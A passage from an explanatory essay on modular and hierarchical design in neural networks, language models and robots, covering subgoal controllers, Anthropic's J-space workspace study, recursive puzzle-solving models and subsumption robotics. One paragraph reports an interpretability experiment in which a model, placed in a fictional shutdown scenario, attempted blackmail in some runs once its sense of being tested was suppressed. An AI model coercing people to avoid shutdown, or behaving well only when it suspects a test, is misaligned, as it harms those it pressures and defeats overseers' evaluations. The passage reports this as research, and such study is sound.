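One is a change of goals that leaves the sub-goals the same, which Kashtan and Alon simulated in 2005. For example, a device might receive two on/off signals from the left and two from the right. On some days, it has to respond only if exactly one signal is on from each side. On other days, it has to respond if exactly one signal is on from at least one side. Of the 16 possible combinations of signals, four call for a response under the first rule and 12 under the second, so changing the rule reverses the correct answer in eight cases.

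When the rule switches, a device with one module for each side and a final part that combines their results has to change only the final part. A device that mixes all four signals from the start may have to change many connections. When the rule keeps switching, evolution can favour the modular device because it recovers sooner. If the rule never switched, the device that mixes the signals might do just as well.

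Salatiello reports that Clune and colleagues found in 2013 that networks also become modular when there is pressure to minimise the cost of connections, even if the task stays the same. Linking every pair among eight units takes 28 connections. Two fully linked groups of four, joined by a single connection, need only 13, so a task that divides into two halves can be done with less than half the wiring. If every unit had to exchange signals with every other, removing links would damage performance.

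Achterberg and colleagues (2023) studied networks with a similar bias towards short connections. Salatiello reports that these networks had low average activity and mixed selectivity, where a single unit responds to several features of a task. Modular wiring therefore doesn't guarantee that each unit has only one job. Mixed selectivity is also common in brains.

The third condition is training one network on several tasks. Salatiello cites two studies in which this promoted modularity. Yang and colleagues (2019) studied recurrent networks, which carry their state from step to step like the coffee network, and Dobs and colleagues (2022) studied networks that process images. As with changing goals, the reason may be that a part several tasks need is worth keeping intact while the rest varies.

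This condition is the most likely to apply to language models. The designers of a transformer fix its connections in advance, so training usually gains nothing by shortening them. But the text it learns from includes recipes, proofs, arguments and computer programs, and predicting all of these involves many tasks that share parts. The modules found in small experimental networks are a reason to look for modules in language models, but they are not evidence that language models have them.

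### Subgoals inside a sequence predictor

A network that predicts one step at a time might seem unable to represent anything longer than a step. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, tested this with networks that watched other agents at work. ("Autoregressive" means that the network predicts each item in a sequence from the ones before it.)

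In one environment, agents moved around a grid. In the other, they controlled each joint of a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. Every task was to visit certain coloured places in a set order while avoiding walls and ignoring other colours. The networks learned to predict an agent's next action from what it had seen and done so far. The training data contained no rewards and no labels for where the agent was heading.

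In the grid world, the researchers then looked for subgoals in the network's running representation using linear probes, which are classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activity values. The probes could identify which place an agent was heading for, and their confidence rose as the agent took more steps. They worked best from the fourth of the network's six layers onwards.

To find out whether the network could use this information, the researchers trained a small controller for each subgoal. While the network ran, the active controller changed the running representation at one layer:

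e ← e + Ue

Here e is the list of activity values and U is a table of numbers that turns those values into a correction. With the controller for blue switched on, the network produced the whole series of movements that took the agent to the blue place. By switching controllers on in the right order, the researchers got the network to complete longer tasks with a high success rate, without retraining the network itself. These tasks had subgoals in orders it had not been trained on.

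Controllers worked best near the middle of the network, although probes could still read the subgoal in the last layer. This makes sense if the later layers turn the subgoal into a movement, because by the last layer it is too late to change the plan. The result also shows why reading information from a network can't replace intervening on it.

So far, people had chosen the controllers. The researchers next added a second network, the metacontroller, which learned to choose them without labels. At each step it proposes a new code z̃ for a controller, and a switch β determines how much of the proposal to accept:

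zₜ = βₜz̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ)zₜ₋₁

If β is near 0, the current controller stays in place, and if β is near 1, the new one replaces it. The metacontroller received no information about when subgoals began or ended, and its training did not explicitly reward infrequent switching. It still learned to keep each controller for many steps and to switch almost exactly when the agent changed subgoal. Each controller therefore works as an option of the kind Sutton proposes for OaK.

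These options made learning from rewards much easier. The researchers set harder tasks and gave a single reward at the end, only if the agent had visited every place in the right order. The original network, choosing one action at a time, had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of earning the reward by luck, so ordinary reinforcement learning had almost nothing to learn from. A system that chose among controllers learned to succeed at a high rate, while none of the comparison methods did so within a million attempts. One of those methods had to choose a new controller at every step. It started fairly well but didn't improve, probably because the credit for each reward was spread over too many choices.

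Kobayashi and colleagues compare the metacontroller to LeCun's configurator, and their method partly explains how such a module could learn to divide a task into subgoals. But the tasks had clear subgoals, and the agents in the training data were already pursuing them. The network learned a hierarchy already present in those agents' behaviour, which is easier than inventing a useful one for a new problem. The networks were also small and were trained only on these environments, so the result may not carry over to large language models.

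Researchers also designed the second level, the metacontroller, and froze the first network before attaching it. When they trained both together, the metacontroller usually switched once at the beginning and never again, and later reinforcement learning failed. The uniform network had learned representations that a higher level could use, but someone still had to add that level. This is evidence for combining learned and designed organisation rather than leaving everything to training.

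### A shared workspace in a language model

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a different kind of organisation in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their work was inspired by global workspace theory. According to this theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work in parallel, and we become conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read. The researchers looked for something with the same function in language models, and took no position on whether models have experiences.

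They searched for representations that a model is ready to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change at one layer would affect the words the model goes on to produce:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

Here h is the running representation, taken at the chosen layer and at the end of the network. The average covers 1,000 pieces of text and includes effects on both current and later positions. If moving h by 0.01 in some direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.02 on average, that direction has an effect of 2 on "spider". Averaging over many texts separates the direction's general tendency to make the model say "spider" from its effect in a particular sentence.

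Each word in the model's vocabulary gets a direction in this way. Typically only about 25 of these directions are active at once. The space of such combinations is called the "J-space", and it accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appears in its middle layers, though neither the question nor the answer contains the word. When researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" and left the rest of the representation unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions that depend on an unstated intermediate fact, such swaps produced the answer that matched the swapped-in concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

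Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether any representation of a spider would have had the same effect. They built representations of the intermediate facts without using the lens, then split each into the part inside the J-space and the much larger part outside it. The smaller part had most of the effect on the model's answers. Exchanging it changed the answer on 61% of 90 questions, while exchanging the outside part did so on 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the change from spreading into the J-space.

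Many different processes can use the same workspace contents. For example, replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded only 76 times, and 101 times at double strength. They worked worst for numbers, possibly because the model handles small numbers outside the workspace or because the lens does not capture its representation of them properly.

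The model also seems to use the workspace for planning. Given a first line that ended in "night", it planned to end the second with "fight" and wrote "coming fight". When the researchers replaced the planned "fight" with "light" before the end of the line, it wrote "morning light". The planned rhyme had therefore affected the choice of an earlier word.

### What the model can do without it

If the workspace is specialised, some abilities should survive damage to it. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model short passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a well-known author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and could still detect when a French sentence interrupted the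 Spanish. For these more automatic tasks, the model must have used information about the language from outside the J-space.

The same thing happened with the length of a line of text. Changing the count in the J-space from the forties to the sixties changed the model's answer when the researchers asked for the length, but not where the model ended its next line.

The broadest test removed the ten most active J-space directions at every position, across a range of layers. At the strongest setting, accuracy on questions that depend on an unstated intermediate fact fell almost to zero. The model could still judge whether sentences were grammatical, classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Its translations, summaries and sonnets became much worse, scoring well below those of an undamaged Haiku 4.5.

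Scores on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, were also among those that fell well below Haiku's, so Anthropic's summary for general readers oversimplifies when it says that the J-space isn't involved in recalling simple facts. The division may depend more on how the model has to answer than on whether it needs a fact, since choosing from four options is easier than producing the answer unaided.

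The damaged model also did much better on mathematical word problems when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the text stored some of the intermediate results. This suggests that a runtime that lets a model keep notes can make up for limits inside the network, at least when the problem can be put into words.

The survival of grammar suggests that language depends largely on other parts of the network, but doesn't show which ones. Neuroscientists identify the brain's language areas by comparing responses to sentences with responses to strings of nonwords, and researchers can make the same comparison for the units of a language model. A unit that responds more to sentences is language-selective, but the network might not depend on it. Researchers can test this by disabling the language-selective units and comparing the damage with that from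 disabling the same number of random units. The language-selective units are specialised for language if disabling them harms grammar far more than disabling random units does, while reasoning survives. If grammar and reasoning suffer equally, the units are important but not specialised.

Anthropic conducted the workspace study on its own models, so outside scrutiny matters. It published *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* with contributions from invited experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the neuroscientific theory behind the study. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say that their questions were part of the reason the researchers revised their report. *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the method, reproduces a small example on an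 openly available model. Repeating the large experiments on such models would give better evidence that the workspace is a general product of training.

### A hub is not a module

The workspace appears only in some of the model's layers. The lens finds little that makes sense in roughly the first third of the layers. Abstract content then appears and lasts until shortly before the end, where the representation becomes mostly about the next word. For the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, then 42 at a later layer, then the answer, 49.

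Training can give the layers different roles, but it doesn't turn them into levels of a hierarchy. The layers are not even ordered by abstraction, because the last ones are more concrete than the middle ones.

The workspace is not a module in Simon's sense either, because it interacts unusually strongly with the rest of the system. In the middle layers, the next feed-forward step amplifies J-space directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. Some attention heads (the components that move information between positions in the text) also seem to specialise in passing on J-space content. When Gurnee and colleagues disabled the 1% of heads that did this most, the model reported a concept they had planted in its activity in 9% of trials, down from 54%. Its most likely next word changed at only 5% of positions in ordinary text, compared with 2% when they disabled random heads.

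That is good evidence that these heads are specialised, but weaker evidence that they are separable, since nobody moved them to another model or retrained the rest of the network around them. Gurnee and colleagues say they haven't found clearly isolated modules outside the workspace.

The simulated robots come closer to having separable parts. Each subgoal's controller kept working when the researchers changed which subgoals came before and after it, as a good module should. But a controller is only a table of corrections for one network, and it couldn't take the robot anywhere without that network's ability to move it.

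### Whose goals are they?

When a controller for blue is switched on, the simulated ant gets to the blue place even if the walls are in new positions. It can reach a fixed goal in different ways, but this goal belongs to the controller, the network and the simulated body together. The controller does nothing to keep itself switched on, and the same network would just as readily move the ant towards red if someone switched controllers.

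The workspace can also affect what the whole model tries to do. Gurnee and colleagues put Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never did so in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from its workspace, it mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. The workspace held an assessment of the situation that influenced the model's choice, but the experiment gives no evidence that the workspace had goals that the rest of the model lacked.

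This is the biggest difference from the cells in Levin's account, which can pursue small goals of their own when they lose contact with the body. To find similar behaviour in a trained network, researchers would have to disturb one part's state when restoring it would not benefit the rest of the network, and see whether the part restored it anyway. Ordinary training does little to favour this behaviour, because it adjusts every weight to improve the whole network's performance. Specialised parts can improve that performance, as can representations of subgoals that other parts can switch between. A part that restored its own state would help only if that state was useful to the whole network.

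## Whether built-in modules and levels improve AI systems

Uniform networks can learn specialised parts and even subgoals, so designers who build in modules or levels need to show that building them in helps. The best evidence comes from controlled comparisons that change only how a system is organised. Leaderboards can't provide this evidence because the systems on them usually differ in data, size and training as well as design.

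Comparing models of the same size can also mislead if they do different amounts of calculation. Suppose one model runs a network of ten million weights once, and another runs two modules of five million weights eight times each. The second does eight times as much calculation, so if it scores higher, the reason could be its modules or just the extra calculation.

### Options

A common way to build levels into a reinforcement learning agent is to give it options, though Sutton's OaK would have to create its own. Each option specifies the situations in which it may start, a policy (a rule for choosing actions), and a condition for stopping. A household robot's option for leaving a room might start anywhere in the room, steer towards the door, and stop once the robot is in the corridor. The upper level chooses among options, and the chosen option's policy controls the movements.

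If an agent acts for 1,000 steps and each option lasts 10, the upper level makes only 100 choices. With fewer choices, it is easier to work out which of them led to a reward.

Rewards can also be much easier to find. Suppose an agent has four possible actions at each step, and only one sequence of 30 actions earns a reward. An agent that acts at random will find it about once in a billion billion attempts. If the agent instead chooses among four options that last ten steps each, and the right three in a row earn the reward, it will succeed at random about once in 64 attempts.

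This assumes that someone has already supplied the right options. Otherwise, the agent has to learn both the options and how to choose among them, and a bad set could make the reward impossible to reach. Even good options limit the agent, because once it has committed to ten steps, it can't change course after three. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes this as a trade-off in which hierarchical methods often perform slightly below the optimum but can save a lot of time and memory.

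### Why levels helped a simulated robot

An agent that has all the relevant information about its situation can, in principle, act perfectly even if it chooses each action separately. Levels can therefore help such an agent only by making good behaviour easier to learn. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) investigated how levels do this in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*

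In four tasks, a simulated four-legged robot had to get through a maze or push blocks around. In the best hierarchical agent, an upper network set a nearby target position once every ten steps, and a lower network moved the robot's joints to reach it. This agent did well on tasks where ordinary single-level agents made almost no progress.

Levels may help because they make it easier to learn from experience. For example, it may be simpler to judge whether going to the door was a good idea than to judge a single movement of the knee. Levels may also help by leading the robot to explore more widely, which gives it better experience to learn from.

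To separate these explanations, Nachum and colleagues trained a flat agent on data that came 30% from the hierarchical agent's experience and 70% from its own. The flat agent did about as well as the hierarchical agent on three tasks and slightly worse on the maze, as long as it learned from the rewards over several steps at a time instead of one. So it could learn the tasks from good experience, and its main difficulty had been collecting that experience.

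A random walk shows why longer actions help with exploration. If a robot takes 1,000 steps and picks a new direction before each one, it typically ends up about 32 steps from where it started. If it keeps each direction for ten steps, it typically ends up about 100 steps away.

Nachum and colleagues then gave flat agents this advantage directly. One system switched between an agent that sought rewards and an agent that headed for random places. Another trained five reward-seeking agents and let one, picked at random, act for several steps at a time. Neither system had an upper level that learned to direct a lower one, but each matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks.

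However, each of these systems had several separate networks. Performance fell when Nachum and colleagues merged these into one network with several outputs, and also when they merged the upper and lower networks of the hierarchical agent. Separate modules therefore helped even where a separate level of command didn't. This may be partly because the networks had conflicting jobs, such as reaching a random place and earning a reward.

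The study covered only four tasks, and the upper level always chose at fixed intervals. It didn't test whether skills learned for one task help with another, which may be where levels are most useful. Later work, such as Kobayashi and colleagues' experiments with learned controllers, is consistent with the emphasis on exploration.

### A fast module and a slow module

The best-studied recent attempt to build levels into a network is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) drew on the idea that higher brain areas guide lower ones and work more slowly. They also wanted a small network to do more calculation by running many times before it answers.

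HRM has two modules, each a small transformer with a state of its own:

l ← f_L(l, h, x), at every step

h ← f_H(h, l), once every T steps

Here x is the problem, l is the state of the fast module, and h is the state of the slow one. The fast module updates l several times while h stays fixed. The slow module then uses the result to update h, which gives the fast module a new starting point. The main version makes two fast updates per cycle (T = 2) and runs the cycle twice, so one pass through the model has four fast updates and two slow ones. The model computes its answer from h.

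HRM's modules run at two speeds because a recurrent network often settles too early, after which more steps hardly change anything. The fast module can settle, but each update of the slow module sets it going again. The slow module therefore ranks higher both in timescale and, to a limited extent, in its control over the fast module.

Wang and colleagues tested HRM on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. With only 27 million weights and about 1,000 training examples, HRM scored 40.3%. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a much larger language model of the time, scored 34.5%.

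### What produced the score

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, then did its own tests. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on a hidden set of similar puzzles and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the benchmark. The 32% score is still impressive for such a small model, and a model that had merely overfitted to the public puzzles would probably have done much worse.

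ARC Prize also ran ablations, which remove or replace one part of a system to find out how much it contributes. In the most important one, researchers replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the training process the same. The transformer scored within about five percentage points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its settings for the task. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the gap.

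Most of HRM's performance came from a loop around its modules. After each pass, the model can run again from the state it has reached, and during training it is corrected every time. A second pass raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled it. The loop mattered most in training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained with a single pass, even when it was allowed only one pass in the test.

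*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Over 16 steps, HRM and simpler transformers that also ran repeatedly made steadily fewer errors, while a plain transformer still had more than 30 wrong cells. Repetition clearly helps with these puzzles, but a network doesn't need levels to repeat its computation.

Another of ARC Prize's ablations shows how narrow HRM's abilities are. Its training data included the worked examples from the test puzzles, though not the answers it had to produce. When researchers trained it on those examples alone, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% originally. HRM also identified each puzzle by a code it had to have seen in training, so it couldn't attempt a new puzzle without being retrained, which would be a serious limitation for an agent that has to handle new situations.

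### One small network instead of two

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, argued that HRM could be much simpler. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses a single two-layer network to update both the slow and fast states. She also explained these states without referring to the brain. The slow state is the model's current answer, and the fast state is its intermediate reasoning.

TRM updates its intermediate reasoning six times, then its answer once, and repeats the cycle. With 7 million weights, it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. A version with 5 million weights solved 87.4% of Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, while HRM solved 55.0%.

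When Jolicoeur-Martineau gave TRM separate networks for the two jobs, its Sudoku score fell to 82.4%. The change also doubled the number of weights, so the drop isn't strong evidence against separate modules. A single network of the same larger size did worse, at 79.5%. The larger networks may have scored lower because they could more easily memorise the training set, which had only 1,000 distinct puzzles.

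A change in training made far more difference. HRM's training calculates weight adjustments from only the last fast update and the last slow one, while TRM's uses all seven updates in the last cycle. When Jolicoeur-Martineau trained TRM with the shorter calculation, its score fell from 87.4% to 56.5%, almost as low as HRM's.

TRM dropped the separate network for each level, but it still has two levels in one sense, since its answer changes more slowly than its working. Having two levels seemed to matter, because a version with a single state solved only 71.9% of the Sudoku puzzles.

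### Tests with more equal conditions

*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) compared shared and separate modules with the same total number of weights. The shared network did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1. Separate modules did slightly better on Sudoku and on predicting patterns in the Game of Life, in which simple rules turn cells on and off. There was almost no difference on arithmetic.

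Training again had a much larger effect than the modules. In the arithmetic task, the model had to fill in the missing operators in a sum. Shakhvalieva and colleagues compared two training runs that calculated weight changes from the same number of updates, but from different parts of the cycle. On sums whose results were larger than any in the training data, one model was right 71% of the time and the other 18%. When training has effects this large, researchers can easily credit a new architecture with an improvement that came from its training.

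In *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026) tested whether an extra level helps by adding an intermediate one to HRM, TRM and the Universal Reasoning Model, a related design that updates a single state. The extra level added no weights and gave no consistent advantage, even in HRM, where it came with much more computation. In one pair of HRM runs, both versions filled in about 60% of the cells correctly. In another, the original got 58% right and the version with the extra level got 42%.

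However, Neri and colleagues had only one graphics processor and trained their models far less than the original developers did. Almost none of the models solved a whole puzzle at the first attempt, with or without the extra level, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a third level would help a well-trained model.

### Different speeds in one network

Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, found a way to keep different timescales without having two states. Their model, STRM, has one state made up of many numbers, and some of them change faster than others. Each time the network runs, it updates each number as follows:

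s ← (1 − a)s + ao

Here s is the old value, o is the network's new output, and a is the rate of change. The fastest numbers have a = 1, so they keep only the latest output. The slowest have a = 1/49, so after 30 more runs they still keep about 54% of an earlier output's contribution ((48/49)³⁰ ≈ 0.54). With a = 1/7, only about 1% would be left. STRM reads its answer from the slower half of the numbers, so the faster half can serve as working memory.

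Glass and colleagues gave STRM and TRM the same data, number of weights and amount of computation. At their best, STRM solved 92.1% of the Sudoku puzzles and TRM solved 88.3%. STRM also did better on a mixture of six kinds of pencil puzzle (84.7% to 76.3%). The two did about equally well on mazes.

The ablations are more informative than the comparison with TRM. The final model solved 55.0% of the Sudoku puzzles when every rate was set to 1, so that the state kept nothing from earlier outputs. It solved 81.9% when every rate was set to 1/7, and 91.2% with the full range of rates. Most of the improvement came from averaging over time, but having several timescales added another nine points.

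This is the clearest case here of designed levels helping when data, model size and computation are equal. STRM's levels are very modest, though. They are ordered by timescale, not divided into a planner and a worker. Each result also comes from only one or two training runs, and Glass and colleagues were testing their own design, although they say they tuned TRM's settings thoroughly too.

The different speeds seem to help because the slower numbers make it harder for the model to memorise answers. Without averaging, the model got 99.3% of its training puzzles right but only 55.0% of new ones. With the full range of rates, it did slightly worse on the training puzzles, at 95.6%, but far better on new ones.

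### Sending work to different modules

Levels are only one kind of structure that designers can build in. They can also give a network modules that work side by side, with something to decide which of them to use. Salatiello describes such systems with a short formula:

f(x) = g(r(x))

The router r selects which modules process the input x, and g combines their outputs, often as a weighted sum. For example, if two modules output 10 and 20 and the router gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the combined output is 13.

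Soft routing runs every module and weights each one's output, while hard routing saves computation by running only the chosen modules. Mixture-of-experts language models use hard routing. If a layer has 64 subnetworks, or "experts", and the router sends each token to two of them, the model can store what it has learned across all 64 while running only two per token.

This saving is a good reason to use experts, but it complicates comparisons with uniform networks. The layer with experts can be compared with a uniform network that does the same amount of calculation per token but has 1/32 as many weights, or with one that has the same number of weights but does 32 times as much calculation per token. A developer short of computing power will care more about the first comparison, and one short of memory about the second.

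Hard routing is also difficult to train. A small change to the router usually has no effect on which modules run, but occasionally it switches them abruptly, so gradients provide little information about how to adjust the router. In mixture-of-experts models, the router's scores also determine how much weight each chosen expert's output gets. Training can therefore adjust those scores smoothly, although it gets no direct information about how the other experts would have performed. Salatiello's conclusion that hard-routed models can't learn through ordinary gradient descent alone is thus too strong for mixture-of-experts models.

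Nothing in the formula guarantees that each subnetwork will specialise in its own subject, despite the name "expert". If the router sent tokens to experts at random, every expert would have to learn a bit of everything, and disabling one would slightly damage all the model's abilities. The model would have separate modules, but they would not have specialised functions. Or if one expert happened to do slightly better early in training, the router might send it more tokens. The extra training would improve that expert and attract still more tokens, until the other experts received almost none.

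The same problem can affect levels. Neri and colleagues point out that updating at different times does not guarantee that the states in their models will learn complementary functions. Researchers would have to disable the states to find out whether they have specialised, as they would with parts of a brain or a uniform network.

Salatiello's engineering reasons for using modules apply even to a finished model. Developers often insert small modules between the layers of a trained network and train only those:

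new output = l(x) + f(x)

Here l is the original layer, which stays fixed, and f is the added module. A hospital and a law firm could use the same large model with different small modules, and removing a module would restore the original exactly. Sharing the large model saves a lot of training. New skills also can't overwrite old ones, because the weights behind the old skills never change.

### When built-in structure is worth having

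Separate networks helped Nachum's robot but made no consistent difference to puzzle solvers. This is probably because the robot's networks had different objectives, while the puzzle solvers' modules both contributed to the same answer. If so, designers should separate jobs that would otherwise interfere with each other, but shouldn't expect much benefit from dividing a single job.

Levels that work at different timescales helped in two situations. Longer actions helped the robot find rewards when they were rare, though simpler exploration methods did nearly as well. Slow-changing states helped puzzle solvers avoid memorising when training data were scarce. Different timescales may also help with planning, judging by the results reported for the hierarchical version of LeCun's JEPA.

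If built-in structure mainly makes up for a lack of data, its advantage should shrink as data grow, as Sutton's bitter lesson would suggest. Glass and colleagues found that another recursive model, RSM, solved only about 20% of the Sudoku puzzles after training on 1,000 examples. Its developer had reported 97.5% after training on 3.8 million and allowing extra passes in the test. Researchers could test the idea directly by training STRM with one rate and with many on larger and larger sets of puzzles. The different rates would be a substitute for data if the nine-point gap closed, but would be helping in some other way if it stayed open.

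## What robots show about layered control

The puzzle solvers in these comparisons could take as long as they needed over each answer, but a robot can't, because people and objects keep moving while its software works out what to do. A two-legged robot may also fall over in that time.

Until the mid-1980s, the software of most mobile robots turned sensor readings into a model of the world, planned a route through the model, and then carried out the plan. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) explains why this often failed. The world could change while the robot was planning, and if one step went wrong, the robot carried on with the rest of the plan, so researchers sometimes had to chase it to press its emergency stop button.

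### Avoid, wander, explore

In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1986) gave each part of the system a complete behaviour instead of separating sensing, planning and movement. He called this design the subsumption architecture. Its "layers" are levels in the sense used here, ordered by command, because a higher layer can override a lower one.

His robot was about 75 centimetres tall, with a ring of 12 sonar sensors that measured the distance to nearby objects. It had three levels:

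- Avoid. Each detected object counts as a force pushing the robot away. The force falls with the square of the distance, so an object one metre away pushes four times as hard as one two metres away. The software adds up the forces, and the robot moves off if the total is large enough. It also halts if something is straight ahead.
- Wander. Every ten seconds or so, this level picks a new direction. It combines the direction with the forces from the avoid level, so the robot bends its course around obstacles.
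- Explore. When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, this level stops it from wandering, looks for a corridor of open space, and sends it that way.

Each level consists of small programs that send messages to one another along fixed connections. When the wander level sends a direction, that message replaces the avoid level's command just before the command reaches the program that turns the robot. Brooks called this suppression. It lasts for a set time after each message, so if the messages stop, the avoid level's commands get through again. The avoid level keeps calculating throughout, and its emergency halt still works.

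With only the first level running, the robot found an open space and stayed there until something approached. Two people could herd it through doorways. It ran for several hours without hitting anything, though Brooks admits that the people moving around it were careful to go slowly. With all three levels, it could reach the far side of a room, detouring around people who walked in front of it.

Sometimes a sonar error led the robot to choose a destination behind a wall. It would approach the wall until the pull of the destination and the push of the wall roughly cancelled out, and then stop. After the robot had been idle for a few seconds, the explore level would start looking for another corridor, so the robot recovered even though none of its programs could have diagnosed the error.

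Brooks could test the robot as soon as it had one level, and he never had to change that level when he added another. If a higher level took too long to answer, the lower ones still did something sensible. This delegation resembles the way a cat can walk without its cortex. Bryson (2010), in *Structuring Intelligence*, finds it ironic that journalists and philosophers took Brooks's work as evidence against structured intelligence, since the design is both modular and hierarchical.

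### Why the approach stalled

Brooks wanted robots that could look after themselves for days, weeks and months. He listed eight levels of ability, the highest being to reason about how objects behave and change plans accordingly. The 1986 robot had the first two levels and part of the third. Its vision program wasn't ready, so it used sonar to find corridors.

The most ambitious subsumption robot was Herbert, which looked for drinks cans in an office and collected them. Gat found no record of Herbert completing the whole task flawlessly. When Gat was writing, more than a decade after Brooks's paper, no other subsumption robot had matched Herbert's abilities.

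One problem was that the levels weren't separate enough. Gat quotes a critique by Hartley, who found that higher levels interfered with the internal workings of lower ones. A small change to a low level, or to the vehicle itself, could mean redesigning the whole controller. With eight levels, 28 pairs might conflict if each level can interfere with any level below it, compared with seven if each level deals only with its neighbours.

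Lack of memory was another problem. Subsumption robots stored as little information as possible because stored information can go out of date, but the right action in a given scene can depend on what the robot has already done. In the same corridor, a robot that has just picked up a can should turn back, while one still looking for a can should go on. A robot with no memory may also drive into a wall it detected a moment ago, because sonar can bounce off a smooth wall at an angle and never return.

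Hartley also objected to the fixed order of command, because a low level should sometimes override a high one. For example, a robot about to fall downstairs should stop without waiting for a higher level to allow it.

Gat's small robot Tooth, finished in 1989, kept the levels, but its higher levels gave lower ones information or advice instead of replacing their outputs. It searched for foam coffee cups, picked them up and took them to a light bulb. Tooth and a similar outdoor robot together ran dozens of trials without failing. Tooth's job was easier than Herbert's, though, and it had little agency, because the only way to give it a different job was to rewrite its program.

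Around 1990, three groups working more or less independently arrived at the same three-part solution. A controller runs fast feedback loops, such as following a wall. A sequencer chooses which loop to run and keeps track of what has happened so far. A planner does the slow calculations about the future. The robot may change behaviour several times before the planner finishes.

Gat thinks the three parts recur because they handle different information. The controller depends on the present, the sequencer on the past and the planner on predictions. He also says a controller should be able to detect its own failures, since no one can build one that never fails, so that the sequencer can try something else. In Gat's own version, the sequencer decided when to use the planner, so the slowest level was not in command. Ordering the levels by timescale can therefore give a different result from ordering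 them by command, even in a robot with only three parts.

Bryson reports a rare direct comparison in a simulated world with several goals and threats. An agent that switched its attention among the branches of a hierarchy did better than one that considered everything all the time. She argues that this was purely because the hierarchical program was easier to design and adjust. If so, the advantage might shrink when training replaces the human designer, unless training also handles large numbers of combinations poorly, as Bryson thinks evolution does.

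### Letting the body do some of the work

All these designs put control in software, but the physics of a body can provide some of it too. Pezzulo and Levin include this among their design principles. The classic examples are passive dynamic walkers, which the engineer Tad McGeer developed around 1990. They have legs but no motors, sensors or computer, and they walk down a gentle slope with each leg swinging forward like a pendulum.

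A simplified equation shows why a walker can keep a steady pace:

m g L sin γ = k v²

The left side is the energy gained from gravity in one step, where m is the walker's mass, g is the strength of gravity, L is the step length and γ is the slope angle. The right side is the energy lost when a foot hits the ground, which rises with the speed v, and k is a constant that depends on the machine. A walker going too fast loses more energy than it gains, so it slows down, and one going too slowly speeds up. It can therefore recover from a small push without detecting the push, though a large one will knock it over.

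Walking this way takes very little energy. On a slope of 1 in 50, a ten-kilogram walker descends two metres for every 100 metres it walks, so gravity supplies about 196 joules. Engineers compare machines by dividing the energy each one uses by its weight and the distance it travels. For this walker, the result equals the slope, 0.02. On level ground, motors would have to replace the energy lost at each step, and would lose some energy as heat themselves. But they wouldn't have to force each joint along a precise path, as the motors of many walking robots do.

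A passive walker can't turn, stop or climb, so it has hardly any agency. But if it were the lowest level of a larger system, the level above would have much less to do. The walker also shows that a low level can absorb disturbances without learning or changing its rules, as long as those rules suit the job. This is evidence against any strong version of Bennett's view that lower levels have to adapt.

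### One policy from sensors to movements

The robots of the 1990s needed people to write each behaviour by hand. Many roboticists now train a single policy, a neural network that takes in sensor readings and puts out movements. Often a person first operates the robot by remote control, and training then adjusts the network to copy what the person did:

minimise Σ ‖π(oₜ) − aₜ‖²

Here oₜ is what the robot sensed at time t, aₜ is the operator's action, and π is the policy. The sum adds up the squared differences between the network's actions and the operator's.

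An advantage of this approach is that nobody has to decide how to divide the job into parts. The robotics company Figure gives an example in *Introducing Helix 02* (2026). Robots have traditionally used separate controllers for walking and handling objects, so they walk, stop, steady themselves, reach, grasp, and then walk again. But lifting something affects a robot's balance, and taking a step changes what it can reach, so controlling the arms and legs with separate modules makes the robot slow and clumsy.

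The main difficulty is speed. A vision-language model, which learns from images and text, can recognise a wide variety of objects and follow spoken or written requests, but it runs slowly. If it runs eight times a second, a robot hand moving at one metre per second travels 12.5 centimetres between runs. With a small network that runs 200 times a second, the hand travels half a centimetre.

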